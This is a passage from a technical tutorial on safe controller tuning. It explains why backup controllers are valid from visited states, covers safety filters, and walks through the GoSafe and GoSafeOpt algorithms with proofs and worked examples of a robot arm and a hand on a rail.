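### Why a safe controller is a backup for every state it visits

Suppose parameters $a$ are safe from $x_0$ and the trial passes through the state $x(t_1)$. If the system's next movement depends only on its current state and its controller (the Markov property), then they are also safe from $x(t_1)$, however the system arrived there.

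The proof is short. The system follows an equation $\dot x = z(x, \pi(x,a))$, where $\pi(x,a)$ is the command that the controller gives in state $x$. The function $z$ is unknown, but both algorithms assume that it is Lipschitz continuous, which ensures that the equation has only one solution from each state. If $a$ takes over at $x(t_1)$, the system therefore repeats the rest of the original trajectory. The minimum over a part of a trajectory cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole, so

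$$g_i(a, x(t_1)) = \min_{t \ge t_1} \bar g_i(x(t)) \;\ge\; \min_{t \ge 0} \bar g_i(x(t)) = g_i(a, x_0) \ge 0.$$

Sukhija and colleagues infer from this that any lower confidence bound on $g_i(a, x_0)$ is also a valid lower bound from every state the trial visited, so a model of safety from the starting state is enough.

The bound can be smaller than the hand's actual closest distance to the wall. Under gain 5, the hand overshoots, swings back and stops for an instant after 3.14 seconds, 0.4 cm short of the target. From there it never comes closer than 4.9 cm to the wall, but the bound carried over from the start to this state is at most 2.9 cm.

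A different controller will rarely bring the system to exactly the same state. Both algorithms therefore also assume a limit $L_x$ on how fast $g_i$ can change with the state, which lets them draw conclusions about nearby states.

The state must include everything that affects the future, so it needs the hand's velocity as well as its position. If the controller has a memory, such as a running total of past errors, the state must include that too. In one simulation by Sukhija and colleagues, the arm follows a target that moves along a path, and the state has seven variables: three positions, three velocities and the progress along the path. Without the progress variable, an early and a late moment in a trial could have the same state, even though the same gains would pull the hand towards different targets.

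The proof also assumes that the trajectory continues forever, but real trials end. Suppose a 10-second trial visits some state after 9 seconds. The measurements show that the controller is safe from that state for one second. If another trial reaches the same state after 2 seconds, the backup has to keep the arm safe for the remaining 8 seconds. The old trial is evidence that it can do so only if, by the end of that trial, the arm had settled into a condition that the controller can maintain.

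### Limits that add up over a trial

Some limits apply to the total over a trial rather than to each moment. Suppose the arm may use at most 10 joules in a trial. If the tested controller uses 6 joules before the switch and the backup uses another 6 afterwards, each stays within the limit, but the trial total of 12 joules exceeds it. This cannot happen with a limit on clearance, because if the arm stays at least 6 cm from the wall both before and after the switch, it does so throughout the trial.

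Under a limit on energy, the suffix of a safe trial is also safe by itself, since it uses no more energy than the whole trial. This argument fails when the program joins the suffix to a different beginning. Under a limit on an average, the suffix can be unsafe even by itself. For example, if the error averages 2 cm in the first half of a trial and 6 cm in the second, the overall average of 4 cm is within a limit of 5 cm, but the average for the second half is not.

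Sukhija and colleagues exclude accumulated costs for this reason. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error, offers two solutions. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) treats the remaining budget as an additional state variable. In the example, it starts at 10 joules, falls as the arm uses energy, and must stay at zero or more, so the limit is again a condition on the current state. A backup that needs 6 joules works only in states with at least 6 joules left, so the switch has to come before the tested controller has used more than 4. The drawbacks are that the state has one more dimension and that a backup that worked with a full budget may not work with a smaller one.

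In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead add the cost accumulated so far in the trial to a pessimistic estimate of the cost the backup will still incur, and switch to the backup before the sum reaches the budget. This estimate requires a learned model of the dynamics. Their guarantee is also weaker for a single trial, because it limits the expected cost, with later costs discounted.

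### What a backup has to do

A backup controller only has to keep the system safe after the switch. It does not have to finish the task, so a controller that performs badly may be good enough. In the pendulum experiments of Baumann and colleagues, the backup just kept the pole balanced. Turning off the motors would have let the pole fall, and it would also make a quadrotor fall.

Control engineers have long used backups in safety filters, which change a controller's commands before they reach the machine, but only when safety requires it. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) define a backup policy by two requirements. The backup must keep the system in a certain set of safe states for good once it is there. It must also bring the system into that set from a surrounding region within a fixed time, without violating a limit on the way. The first requirement solves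 the problem of the trial that ends too early, because the backup can maintain the system's final condition indefinitely.

One such filter, Model Predictive Shielding, simulates running the current controller for one more short interval and then switching to the backup. If the predicted trajectory stays within the limits and ends in a set of states where the backup can keep the system, the current controller may continue. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

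Control barrier functions can use the same information without switching abruptly to the backup controller. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is zero or more inside a safe set. The safety filter limits how fast this number may fall, and the limit gets stricter as the number approaches zero. In the version that Kim and colleagues review, the number is the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the terminal set. This is the same quantity as $g(b, x)$, except that it includes the terminal set margin and covers only a limited prediction time.

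All these filters can interrupt a trial that would have been safe without help, because they check whether the backup could still keep the system safe. In the arm example, gain 20 clears the wall by 0.1 cm, but after about 0.2 seconds the hand is moving too fast for gain 5 to keep it off the wall. If gain 5 is the only backup, a filter that looks one short interval ahead has to interrupt the trial. Another filter, gatekeeper, also tries later switching times. It could predict that gain 20 turns the hand round after 0.72 seconds and that gain 5 can safely take over after that, so it would let the trial continue.

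That prediction requires the equations of motion, as did the table for the arm, which came from solving the equation for $s$. Sukhija and colleagues say their method differs from safety filters in this respect, because the filters need a model of the dynamics, either given or learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, learns a model and uses it to decide when a backup should take over. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt have no such model, so they cannot simulate how an untested controller would continue and may interrupt trials that would have ended safely.

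### Learning where backups work

Without a model, the engineer needs trials to find out which states a backup works from, and those trials have to be safe too. Before the first trial, the engineer knows that the seed is safe from the starting state, but not whether it can rescue an arm already moving towards the wall at 20 cm per second. Testing this directly would mean bringing the arm into that state and risking a collision.

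Both algorithms avoid this risk by starting with controllers they can already certify. GoSafe runs these controllers from new starting states close to those it knows, while GoSafeOpt stores the states that safe trials pass through and compares the current state with them during later trials. Both must gather backups before trying parameters outside the safe set. Baumann and colleagues note that in the reverse order, the algorithm would have to interrupt many trials because it would know too few states from which a backup works.

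## GoSafe: learning where a backup controller works

SafeOpt's safe set contains parameters for trials that all start in the same state $x_0$. In GoSafe, Baumann and colleagues instead use pairs $(a, \tilde x_0)$. A pair belongs to the safe set $S_n$ if the algorithm has certified that a trial with parameters $a$ is safe when it starts in state $\tilde x_0$. Since the system's future depends only on its current state and its controller, it is also safe to switch to $a$ in the middle of a trial whenever the system is in state $\tilde x_0$.

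Projecting $S_n$ onto the parameters gives the backup policies, and projecting it onto the states gives the states from which at least one backup works. The algorithm has to store the pairs themselves because a backup that works from one state may fail from another.

### How the set of pairs grows

A machine's state varies continuously, so GoSafe rounds it to a finite grid $\mathcal{X}_\mu$. Each state $x$ is within $\mu$ of its nearest grid state $[x]_\mu$, measured by the distance $\|\cdot\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. The GP now models each constraint as a function of the parameters and the starting state, so a trial from one state also improves predictions for nearby states.

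Suppose that $(a, \tilde x_0)$ is a certified pair with lower bound $l_n(a, \tilde x_0, i)$ on constraint $i$. For other parameters $a'$ and any real state $x$ that rounds to the grid state $\tilde x_0'$, the two Lipschitz constants give

$$g_i(a', x) \ge l_n(a, \tilde x_0, i) - L_a\|a - a'\|_1 - L_x\left(\|\tilde x_0 - \tilde x_0'\|_1 + \mu\right).$$

The added $\mu$ covers the rounding, since $x$ can be that much further from $\tilde x_0$ than its grid state is. If the right-hand side is zero or more, $a'$ is safe from every state that rounds to $\tilde x_0'$. The update adds all pairs that pass this test for every constraint:

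$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup \bigcap_i \bigcup_{(a, \tilde x_0) \in S_{n-1}} \left\{ (a', \tilde x_0') : l_n(a, \tilde x_0, i) - L_a\|a - a'\|_1 - L_x\left(\|\tilde x_0 - \tilde x_0'\|_1 + \mu\right) \ge 0 \right\}.$$

When the starting state stays the same ($\tilde x_0' = \tilde x_0$), this is SafeOpt's rule with an extra margin of $L_x\mu$. The rule can also certify new starting states for the same controller ($a' = a$). The seed parameters need the same extra margin, so the engineer has to know that $g_i(a, x_0) > L_x\mu$ for each of them.

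The online version of the paper corrects a minor error in the conference version. The conference version left out the union with $S_{n-1}$, so a pair whose lower bound was between 0 and $L_x\mu$ could drop out of the safe set. It also raised the lower bound of every pair found in a monitored trial to at least $L_x\mu$, although completing such a trial proves only that the margin is zero or more.

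### The three stages

In each round, GoSafe checks three stages in a fixed order and runs a trial from the first unfinished one. Baumann and colleagues label the stages S1, S2 and S3 (these are not safe sets). In the formulas below, $w_n = u_n - l_n$ is the width of a confidence interval, and $i = 0$ denotes the objective.

S1 is SafeOpt from the nominal start $x_0$. It picks the most uncertain parameters among the expanders $G_n$ and the maximizers $M_n$:

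$$a_n = \arg\max_{a:\,(a, x_0) \in G_n \cup M_n}\ \max_{i = 0, \dots, q} w_n(a, x_0, i).$$

When none of these intervals is wider than the accuracy $\epsilon$, GoSafe moves on to S2, which also varies the starting state:

$$(a_n, \tilde x_{0,n}) = \arg\max_{(a, \tilde x_0) \in G_n}\ \max_{i = 1, \dots, q} w_n(a, \tilde x_0, i).$$

An expander is now a certified pair for which a good result could certify at least one new pair. S2 does not use the objective or the maximizers, because its purpose is to find more states from which a backup works, and the engineer only cares about performance from $x_0$. Every trial in S1 and S2 uses a certified pair, so it can run without interruption.

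When no expander has an interval wider than $\epsilon$ either, S3 tries parameters that the algorithm has not certified. It still chooses a starting state that has a backup:

$$(a_n, \tilde x_{0,n}) = \arg\max_{\substack{(a, \tilde x_0) \notin S_n \cup \mathcal{E}_f \\ (a', \tilde x_0) \in S_n \text{ for some } a'}}\ \max_{i = 0, \dots, q} w_n(a, \tilde x_0, i).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the pairs whose trials the program has interrupted. During an S3 trial, the program monitors the state and switches to a backup as soon as the rounded state $[x(t)]_\mu$ reaches the border $\partial S_n$. The backup can be any $a'$ for which $(a', [x(t)]_\mu)$ is in $S_n$. A grid state belongs to the border if it has a certified backup but lies less than $2\mu$ from some real state that rounds to a grid state without one.

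If the trial ends without a switch, GoSafe adds the tested pair to the safe set. It then returns to S1 and S2 to explore around the new pair, as it did around the seed.

### Two monitored trials on a small grid

As an example, a hand slides along a rail from 0 to 12 cm and must not pass the 10 cm mark, so $\bar g(x) = 10 - x$. It moves slowly enough that momentum can be ignored, so its position is the whole state. Under each of four gains, the hand moves steadily towards a resting position without overshooting. The nominal start is 2 cm.

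The grid has a point at every whole centimetre, so $\mu = 0.5$. The pairs form a table of 52 cells, with four rows for the gains and 13 columns for the starting positions. Let $L_x = 2$ and $L_a = 7$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each trial measures the safety margin exactly and that the GP gives no information about untried pairs.

| Gain | Resting position (cm) | Margin from the nominal start (cm) | Certified starts after S1 (cm) | Certified starts after S2 (cm) |
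|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 3 | 12 | −2 | none | none |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | none | none |

The seed is gain 1 at 2 cm. S1 runs it and measures a margin of 8 cm. This certifies gain 1 for starts up to 5 cm, since $8 - 2(3 + 0.5) = 1$, and gain 2 for the nominal start, since $8 - 7 - 2 \cdot 0.5 = 0$. Running gain 2 gives a margin of 5 cm, which is too small to certify gain 3.

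S2 then starts gain 1 from 5 cm. The margin is again 5 cm because the hand moves away from the mark, so the trial certifies starts up to 7 cm. A trial from 7 cm has a margin of 3 cm and certifies 8 cm. Certifying 9 cm would require a margin of 3 cm at 8 cm, but the margin there is only 2 cm, so the expansion ends and the border is the grid point at 8 cm.

Now S3 tries gain 3 from the nominal start. The hand moves up the rail towards 12 cm. At 7.5 cm, its position rounds to 8 and the program switches to gain 1, which takes the hand back to 2 cm. The hand has stayed at least 2.5 cm from the mark, and the pair (gain 3, start 2 cm) goes on the interrupted list.

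The next S3 trial uses gain 4 from the same start. The hand settles at 6 cm without reaching the border, so the pair joins the safe set with a measured margin of 4 cm. S1 and S2 can then expand around it and certify gain 4 for all starts from 0 to 8 cm. SafeOpt could not have tried gain 4, because gain 3 separates it from the seed.

### Why interrupted trials get a second chance

An interruption means that the trial reached the edge of the states for which the algorithm had a backup, so the tested parameters may still be safe.

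S2 comes before S3 so that the program doesn't needlessly interrupt safe experiments. If the program had run S3 straight after S1, the border would have been at 5 cm, and the program would have interrupted gain 4 at 4.5 cm, although the hand would have stopped safely at 6 cm.

GoSafe therefore stores the state in which each interruption happened. After each trial, it checks whether these states are still on the border. If one no longer is, GoSafe removes the corresponding pair from the list, and S3 may try it again. In the example, a later S2 stage would move the border from 5 to 8 cm, and gain 4 could then complete a second trial. Gain 3 would come off the list too, but the program would interrupt its second trial at 7.5 cm.

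Until the border moves, the list keeps S3 from repeating an interrupted trial. Baumann and colleagues remark that alternating the stages instead of finishing S1 and S2 first would lead to the same final safe set. But the program would have to interrupt many more trials and repeat them later.

### Joining two regions without a risky trial

Sometimes S2 can reach a separate safe region by itself, because two regions that are separate for one starting state may be connected through other starting states. Take an arm whose motion is linear, so that its overshoot is proportional to the distance from which it starts at rest. The wall is 5 cm behind the target. Suppose that a low gain overshoots by 20 per cent of the starting distance, a medium gain by 70 per cent and a high gain by 10 per cent:

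| Gain | Clearance when starting 10 cm from the target (cm) | Clearance when starting 5 cm from the target (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Medium | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| High | 4.0 | 4.5 |

From the nominal start at 10 cm, the medium gain hits the wall, so SafeOpt stays with the low gains. From 5 cm, all three gains are safe. S2 can therefore move the start closer to the target under the low gain, raise the gain in small steps from there, and then move the start back to 10 cm under the high gain. If the grid is fine enough for the margins along this route, every trial uses a certified pair and the program never has to intervene. S1 can then optimize among the high gains.

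The rail has no such detour. Gain 3 drives the hand past the mark from every starting position, so only a monitored trial can reach gain 4.

### Why the switch comes in time

Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no trial violates a limit at any moment, including the interrupted trials. They assume that every constraint has an RKHS norm of at most $B$ as a function of parameters and starting state together. With $R$ again measuring the noise, the intervals use the multiplier

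$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_{(n-1)(q+1)} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The index of the information gain $\gamma$ contains $q+1$ because each trial measures the objective and all $q$ constraints. If the intervals hold, S1 and S2 are safe because they use only certified pairs. The new part of the proof concerns S3, and it relies on three properties of the safe set:

- Every certified pair has $g_i(a, \tilde x_0) \ge 0$.
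- Every state in the safe set has at least one backup with a margin of $L_x\mu$ or more.
- On the border, every certified backup has this margin.

The first step is to show that a trajectory can't leave the certified states without touching the border. Let $t_2$ be the first time at which the system's state rounds to a grid state without a backup. The trajectory is continuous, so at some slightly earlier time $t_1$ the state was less than $\mu$ from $x(t_2)$. Rounding $x(t_1)$ moves it by at most another $\mu$, which gives

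$$\|x(t_2) - [x(t_1)]_\mu\|_1 < 2\mu.$$

Since $t_1$ is earlier than $t_2$, the grid state $[x(t_1)]_\mu$ still has a backup. It therefore belongs to the border by definition, and the program switches no later than $t_1$. This is also why the definition of the border uses a distance of $2\mu$.

The second step shows that the backup works from there. Its margin from the border state is at least $L_x\mu$, and the real state is at most $\mu$ away, so its margin from the real state is at least $L_x\mu - L_x\mu = 0$. The rest of the trial is therefore safe.

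Before the switch, every state the system passes through rounds to a state whose backup has the same margin. By the same calculation, a working backup exists at every moment, so no state up to the switch violates a limit. If the program never switches, this holds for the whole trial, and the tested pair can join the safe set.

The three properties still hold after the safe set has grown. The Lipschitz update adds only pairs with a margin of at least $L_x\mu$. A completed S3 trial can add a pair with a smaller margin, but the trial's starting state already had a backup with the full margin. That state was not on the border, because the program would otherwise have switched immediately. It can't join the border later, because certified pairs stay certified and so its neighbours keep their backups.

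### What GoSafe eventually finds

Baumann and colleagues first extend SafeOpt's reachability operator to pairs:

$$R^c_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \left\{ (a, \tilde x_0) : \text{some } (a', \tilde x_0') \in S \text{ has } g_i(a', \tilde x_0') - \epsilon - L_a\|a' - a\|_1 - L_x\left(\|\tilde x_0' - \tilde x_0\|_1 + \mu\right) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i \right\}.$$

This covers S1 and S2. To include S3, they add the pairs whose trials would finish without an interruption. Let $x(t)$ be the trajectory from $\tilde x_0$ under $a$. The global operator is then

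$$R_\epsilon(S) = R^c_\epsilon(S) \cup \left\{ (a, \tilde x_0) : (a', \tilde x_0) \in S \text{ for some } a', \text{ and } [x(t)]_\mu \notin \partial R^c_\epsilon(S) \text{ for all } t \right\}.$$

Applying this operator repeatedly to the seed gives the closure $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. By the convergence theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, GoSafe finds parameters that score within $\epsilon$ of the best parameters in this closure for the nominal start.

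The proof bounds the number of trials between one enlargement of the safe set and the next. As long as the set does not grow, S1 and S2 finish after at most $N$ trials, where $N$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{N}{\beta_{n+N}\,\gamma_{(q+1)(n+N)}} \ge \frac{8}{\epsilon^2\ln(1 + \sigma^{-2})},$$

with $\sigma$ measuring the noise. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore makes this bound at least four times as large. After that, S3 can run at most one trial for each uncertified pair, because the interrupted list rules out repeats. If none of these trials succeeds, the safe set already contains everything the operator could add. There are finitely many pairs, so the process ends.

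The argument also requires that learning more never turns a successful trial into an interrupted one. This holds because new certified states can only move the border outwards, so a trajectory that stayed inside the old border stays inside the new one.

The closure contains the best safe parameters overall if their trajectory from $x_0$ never touches the closure's border. On the rail, a gain that brings the hand to rest at 9 cm would be safe but would fail this condition, because the hand would have to pass 7.5 cm on the way.

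### Shortcuts on a real machine

The theorem requires GoSafe to expand the safe set as far as possible, which can take very many trials. Baumann and colleagues suggest fixing the parameters during S2 and varying only the starting state. The fixed parameters should be likely to work from many states, such as the best ones found so far. For the rail, S2 could use only gain 1 and still move the border to 8 cm.

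S2 can also stop early, either after a set number of trials or once the safe set seems large enough. The search for new regions can then use the nominal start only and try the parameters with the widest interval:

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \max_{i = 0, \dots, q} w_n(a, x_0, i).$$

This avoids many pointless trials. On the rail, the full version of S3 might test gain 3 from each of the nine certified starting positions, and the program would interrupt every trial. With the shortcuts, GoSafe loses its guarantee of finding everything within reach, but it found a second safe region on a real pendulum.

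Another adjustment concerns safety, because the proof assumes that the state is measured continuously, whereas a real sensor measures it at intervals. If the hand on the rail moves 2 cm between measurements, it can go from 7.4 cm to 9.4 cm, where there is no certified backup, without the program detecting it at the border.

Baumann and colleagues therefore interrupt a trial when the state comes within a distance $\eta$ of the border. On the rail, $\eta = 1.5$ is enough. The program switches to the backup controller whenever it measures a position above 6.5 cm, so a hand below this at one measurement cannot be past 8.5 cm at the next. Gain 4, which rests at 6 cm, can still complete its trial, but a gain that rests at 7 cm no longer can. In general, the right $\eta$ depends on the sampling rate and on how fast the system can move, and GoSafe has no rule for calculating it.

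### The cost of searching over states

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems*, an early version of the GoSafeOpt paper, that GoSafe is impractical for complex machines. One reason is that S2 has to start trials from states it selects. An engineer can easily place a slow hand at the 5 cm mark of a rail. But if S2 selects a state where an arm is 10 cm from the wall and moving at 20 cm per second, a controller first has to bring the arm into that state, and such a controller is difficult to design without a model of the dynamics.

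The size of the joint space is another obstacle. With 20 grid values for each variable, one gain, a position and a velocity give 8,000 pairs. Three gains and six state variables, which is realistic for a robot arm, give about 512 billion. Storing one 8-byte number for each pair would take about 4 terabytes, and GoSafe needs lower and upper bounds for several functions. The number of trials needed to explore the space fully can also grow exponentially with its dimension.

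A coarser grid reduces the number of pairs, but the larger $\mu$ makes every certification harder. If the rail's grid points were 2 cm apart, the border would be at 6 cm and the program would switch at 5 cm. It would then interrupt gain 4 every time, and GoSafe would miss the second safe region.

Sukhija and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider more than three dimensions challenging, counting parameters and state variables together. Tuning a single gain for an arm that moves along a line already uses all three, since the state consists of a position and a velocity. Baumann and colleagues went beyond three dimensions when they tuned a pendulum with two adjustable gains and a state of two angles and their velocities, but they relied on the shortcuts, and S2 alone took 100 trials.

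The border check also becomes harder as the state space grows. During an S3 trial, the program must check whether the current state is near the border before the next measurement arrives. With many state variables, this search can take too long for a fast machine, and the hand may cross the border before the program switches to the backup controller.

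## GoSafeOpt: collecting backup controllers from past trials

GoSafeOpt starts every trial from the nominal state $x_0$ and learns where backup controllers work by recording the states that its safe trials pass through. It has no stage that searches over starting states.

Sukhija and colleagues store these records as pairs of parameters and states in a set of backups $B_n$. When a trial uses certified parameters $a$, the algorithm adds the pair $(a, x(k))$ for each measured state $x(k)$, starting with $x(0)$. Before the first trial, the set contains only the pair $(a, x_0)$ for each seed $a$.

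Any lower bound $l_n(a,i)$ on the safety of $a$ from the start also holds from every state stored with $a$. The GP therefore only has to model how the constraints depend on the parameters, and the algorithm needs no grid of states. Measuring an arm's state 250 times per second yields 2,500 pairs of parameters and states in a 10-second trial, regardless of how many variables the state has. Twenty trials yield 50,000 pairs, far fewer than GoSafe's grid needs for a robot arm.

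Unlike GoSafe's stage S2, GoSafeOpt also needs no extra trials to find backups, because it gets them from trials it already runs to optimize the controller. However, all stored states lie on the trajectories of safe trials from $x_0$. A backup may also work from states far from these trajectories, but GoSafeOpt cannot search for those states.

### Local safe exploration

GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages. In one, local safe exploration (LSE), it chooses trials and updates the safe set as SafeOpt does, but also stores the measured states as backups.

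The stage ends when

$$\max_{a \in G_{n-1} \cup M_{n-1}}\ \max_{i = 0, \dots, q} w_{n-1}(a, i) < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad S_{n-1} = S_n.$$

As before, $G$ and $M$ hold the expanders and the maximizers, $w$ is the width of a confidence interval, and $i = 0$ denotes the objective. Once the widths meet their condition, further trials of the parameters in $G$ and $M$ would reveal little. But the safe set can keep growing without new information, as it did in the earlier example with $g(a) = \cos a + 0.2$, where the intervals had zero width. The algorithm therefore also continues until an update adds nothing to the safe set.

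### Global exploration

Global exploration (GE) tries parameters that the algorithm has not certified. It picks those with the widest interval on any constraint:

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A} \setminus (S_n \cup \mathcal{E})}\ \max_{i = 1, \dots, q} w_n(a, i).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}$ is GoSafe's list of interrupted trials, but it omits the starting states because these are now always $x_0$. GE also does not use the uncertainty about the objective, whereas GoSafe's stage S3 does.

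The rule tends to pick parameters far from all previous trials. In the arm example with one trial at gain 20, the interval for the clearance is 32 cm wide at gain 30 and 40 cm wide at gain 50. GE would therefore try gain 50 first, although gain 30 is more likely to be safe under the model. This helps the search reach distant regions, while LSE can explore the parameters close to the safe set.

During a GE trial, the program checks a boundary condition at every measurement. If the condition requires it, the program switches to a backup policy for the rest of the trial.

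If the trial ends without a switch, the tested parameters are safe. The algorithm adds them to the safe set with a lower bound of 0 on every constraint, adds the measurements to the GP's data and stores the visited states as backups. It then returns to LSE to explore around the new parameters.

If the program had to switch to a backup, the algorithm adds the trial's parameters to the list $\mathcal{E}$ and records the state in which the switch happened. It discards the trial's other measurements, because a safety value that two controllers produced is not a measurement of $g(a_n)$. It also cannot add the states after the switch to the set of backups in the usual way, because storing them with the backup's bound from $x_0$ could overstate their safety. For example, a backup with a bound of 0.5 from $x_0$ might have a guaranteed margin of only 0.06 from the state where it took over.

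As a result, GE learns little from an interruption. If a trial at gain 45 fails, the interval at gain 46 stays as wide as before, so GE may try 46 later. In their pendulum experiments, Baumann and colleagues instead entered a value of 0 for the reward and the constraint after every interruption, which narrows the intervals nearby and steers the search elsewhere. But these zeros are not real measurements, so the theory behind the confidence intervals does not cover them.

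GoSafeOpt ends when the safe set has stopped growing and no uncertified parameters remain outside $\mathcal{E}$. It then returns the certified parameters with the highest lower bound on the objective.

### The boundary condition

The program receives a measurement only at intervals, so at each one it has to be sure that it can wait for the next. Let the one-step bound $\Xi$ be the greatest distance the state can move between two measurements, whichever controller is in charge. In state $x$, the trial may continue if some stored pair $(a_s, x_s)$ satisfies

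$$l_n(a_s, i) \ge L_x\left(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\right) \quad \text{for every constraint } i.$$

Otherwise, the program switches to the backup with the largest safety margin:

$$a_s^* = \arg\max_{(a_s, x_s) \in B_n}\ \min_{i = 1, \dots, q}\ \left[\, l_n(a_s, i) - L_x\|x - x_s\| \,\right].$$

The same pair must pass the test for every constraint, because one controller must satisfy them all after the switch. The margin for choosing the backup does not include $\Xi$, because the backup takes over immediately.

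Suppose that there is one constraint and one stored pair nearby, with $l = 0.5$, $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.05$. The trial may continue while $0.5 \ge 2(\|x - x_s\| + 0.05)$, which means within a distance of 0.20 from the stored state. If the tested controller moves the arm away from that state, the measurements might look like this:

| Distance from the stored state | Backup's margin now | Smallest possible margin at the next measurement | Decision |
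|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Continue |
| 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Continue |
| 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Continue |
| 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.04 | Switch |

At a distance of 0.22, the backup still has a margin of 0.06, so it can take over safely. If the program waited for another measurement, the distance could grow to 0.27 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The arm cannot leave the zone in which the backup works before the next measurement. The backup is guaranteed to work within $0.5/2 = 0.25$ of the stored state. At the last measurement that allowed the trial to continue, the arm was at most 0.20 away, and it can move at most 0.05 before the next one, so it is still within 0.25. In GoSafe, the engineer sets this allowance through the threshold $\eta$, whereas GoSafeOpt builds it into the test, provided that the engineer knows $L_x$ and $\Xi$.

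The test is also quick, because the algorithm computes the lower bounds between trials and only has to calculate distances during a trial. With six state variables and 50,000 stored pairs, one check requires 300,000 squared differences. At 100 checks per second, that is 30 million per second, which an ordinary computer can manage.

### Why local exploration has to come first

The engineer knows that the seed is safe, but not by how much, so GoSafeOpt starts with a lower bound of 0 for it. This bound protects no neighbourhood, because even at the stored state the test would require $0 \ge L_x\Xi$, which is false for any positive $\Xi$.

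If GE ran first, the program would therefore switch at the first measurement, while the system was still in $x_0$, and a seed would control the entire trial. The trial would be safe but pointless, especially since the algorithm would then discard the measurements.

LSE solves the problem by measuring how safe the seed is. Suppose its first trial measures a safety margin of 0.65, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the prior standard deviation is 1 and the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ is 3. The prediction is then about 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which raises the lower bound from 0 to about 0.50. Every state from that trial now protects a neighbourhood of radius 0.20.

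With $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.05$, a GE trial can begin only when some lower bound is at least 0.10. Since a valid lower bound never exceeds the true margin, LSE trials cannot make a GE trial possible if every controller in the seed's region has a margin below 0.10. GoSafe has a comparable requirement, but the engineer must know beforehand that the seed's margin exceeds $L_x\mu$. With GoSafeOpt, the engineer can find out during the search whether the requirement is met.

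Parameters that GE has just found also start with a bound of 0, but the algorithm can raise that bound before the next round because their trial has already produced a measurement.

### The hand on the rail again

The GoSafe example shows how much stored trajectories can achieve. The hand starts at 2 cm and must not pass 10 cm. Gains 1 to 4 bring it to rest at 2, 5, 12 and 6 cm. Let $L_x = 2$ and $L_a = 7$ as before, and suppose the hand moves at most 0.5 cm between measurements. Trials again measure the safety margin exactly, and the GP gives no information about untried gains.

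| Trial | Stage | Gain | Result | Later trials may continue up to (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LSE | 1 | Stays at 2 cm, margin 8 cm | 5.5 |
| 2 | LSE | 2 | Settles at 5 cm, margin 5 cm | 7.0 |
| 3 | GE | 3 | Switch at 7.2 cm | 7.0 |
| 4 | GE | 4 | Settles at 6 cm, margin 4 cm | 7.5 |
| 5 | GE | 3 | Switch at 7.6 cm | 7.5 |

Gain 1 protects positions up to $2 + 8/2 - 0.5 = 5.5$ cm. Its margin also certifies gain 2, since $8 - 7 = 1$. Gain 2 has a smaller margin, but its trial passes through positions up to 5 cm, so it protects positions up to $5 + 5/2 - 0.5 = 7$ cm.

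GE then tries gain 3. At 7.2 cm, the guaranteed margin is 0.6 cm for gain 2 and negative for gain 1, so the program switches to gain 2, which returns the hand to 5 cm. Gain 4 never takes the hand beyond 6 cm, so its trial finishes, and the algorithm has reached the second safe region. GoSafe had to start the hand from 5 and 7 cm before it could reach that region.

Gain 3 gets another trial because GoSafeOpt, like GoSafe, re-examines its interrupted trials. At the start of each round, it checks each recorded state against the boundary condition using the current backups, and removes from $\mathcal{E}$ the parameters whose state now passes. After the trial with gain 4, the hand may go up to 7.5 cm, which includes the 7.2 cm where the program stopped gain 3. The program stops the new trial at the next measurement and returns gain 3 to $\mathcal{E}$.

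A recorded state can pass the test either because a new safe trial came close to it or because a bound rose. In the example with $l = 0.5$, the program switched at a distance of 0.22. If further LSE trials raise the bound to 0.56, the protected distance grows to 0.23 and the tested parameters can be tried again.

If the system is deterministic, the new trial always gets further than the old one. It goes through the same states up to the point of interruption, and they all still pass the test because the algorithm never removes a stored pair or lowers a bound. Repeating the trial doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, since the program monitors the new trial in the same way as the old one.

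### Why every trial is safe

Theorem 4.1 of Sukhija and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no trial violates a limit at any moment. The proof uses the same confidence interval multiplier as GoSafe and assumes that the intervals hold throughout the run. The safety of LSE then follows from Berkenkamp and colleagues' result for SafeOpt with several constraints, because LSE tries only certified parameters. The new part of the proof concerns GE.

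Consider a GE trial before any switch. At each measurement $x(k)$, some stored pair $(a_s, x_s)$ passed the test. The limit on how fast $g_i$ changes with the state gives

$$g_i(a_s, x(k)) \ge g_i(a_s, x_s) - L_x\|x(k) - x_s\| \ge l_n(a_s, i) - L_x\|x(k) - x_s\| \ge L_x\Xi.$$

The middle step uses the fact that the bound from $x_0$ also holds from the stored state. Until the next measurement, the state moves at most $\Xi$ away from $x(k)$, so $g_i(a_s, \cdot)$ stays at or above zero. A working backup therefore exists at every moment, including between measurements, so every state respects the limits, as shown for monitored trials in general. Different pairs can provide the backup at different times, so no single controller has to serve as the backup for the whole trial.

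Now suppose that the program switches at measurement $k^*$. One measurement earlier, some pair passed the test with an allowance of $\Xi$. The state has since moved by at most $\Xi$, so for this pair

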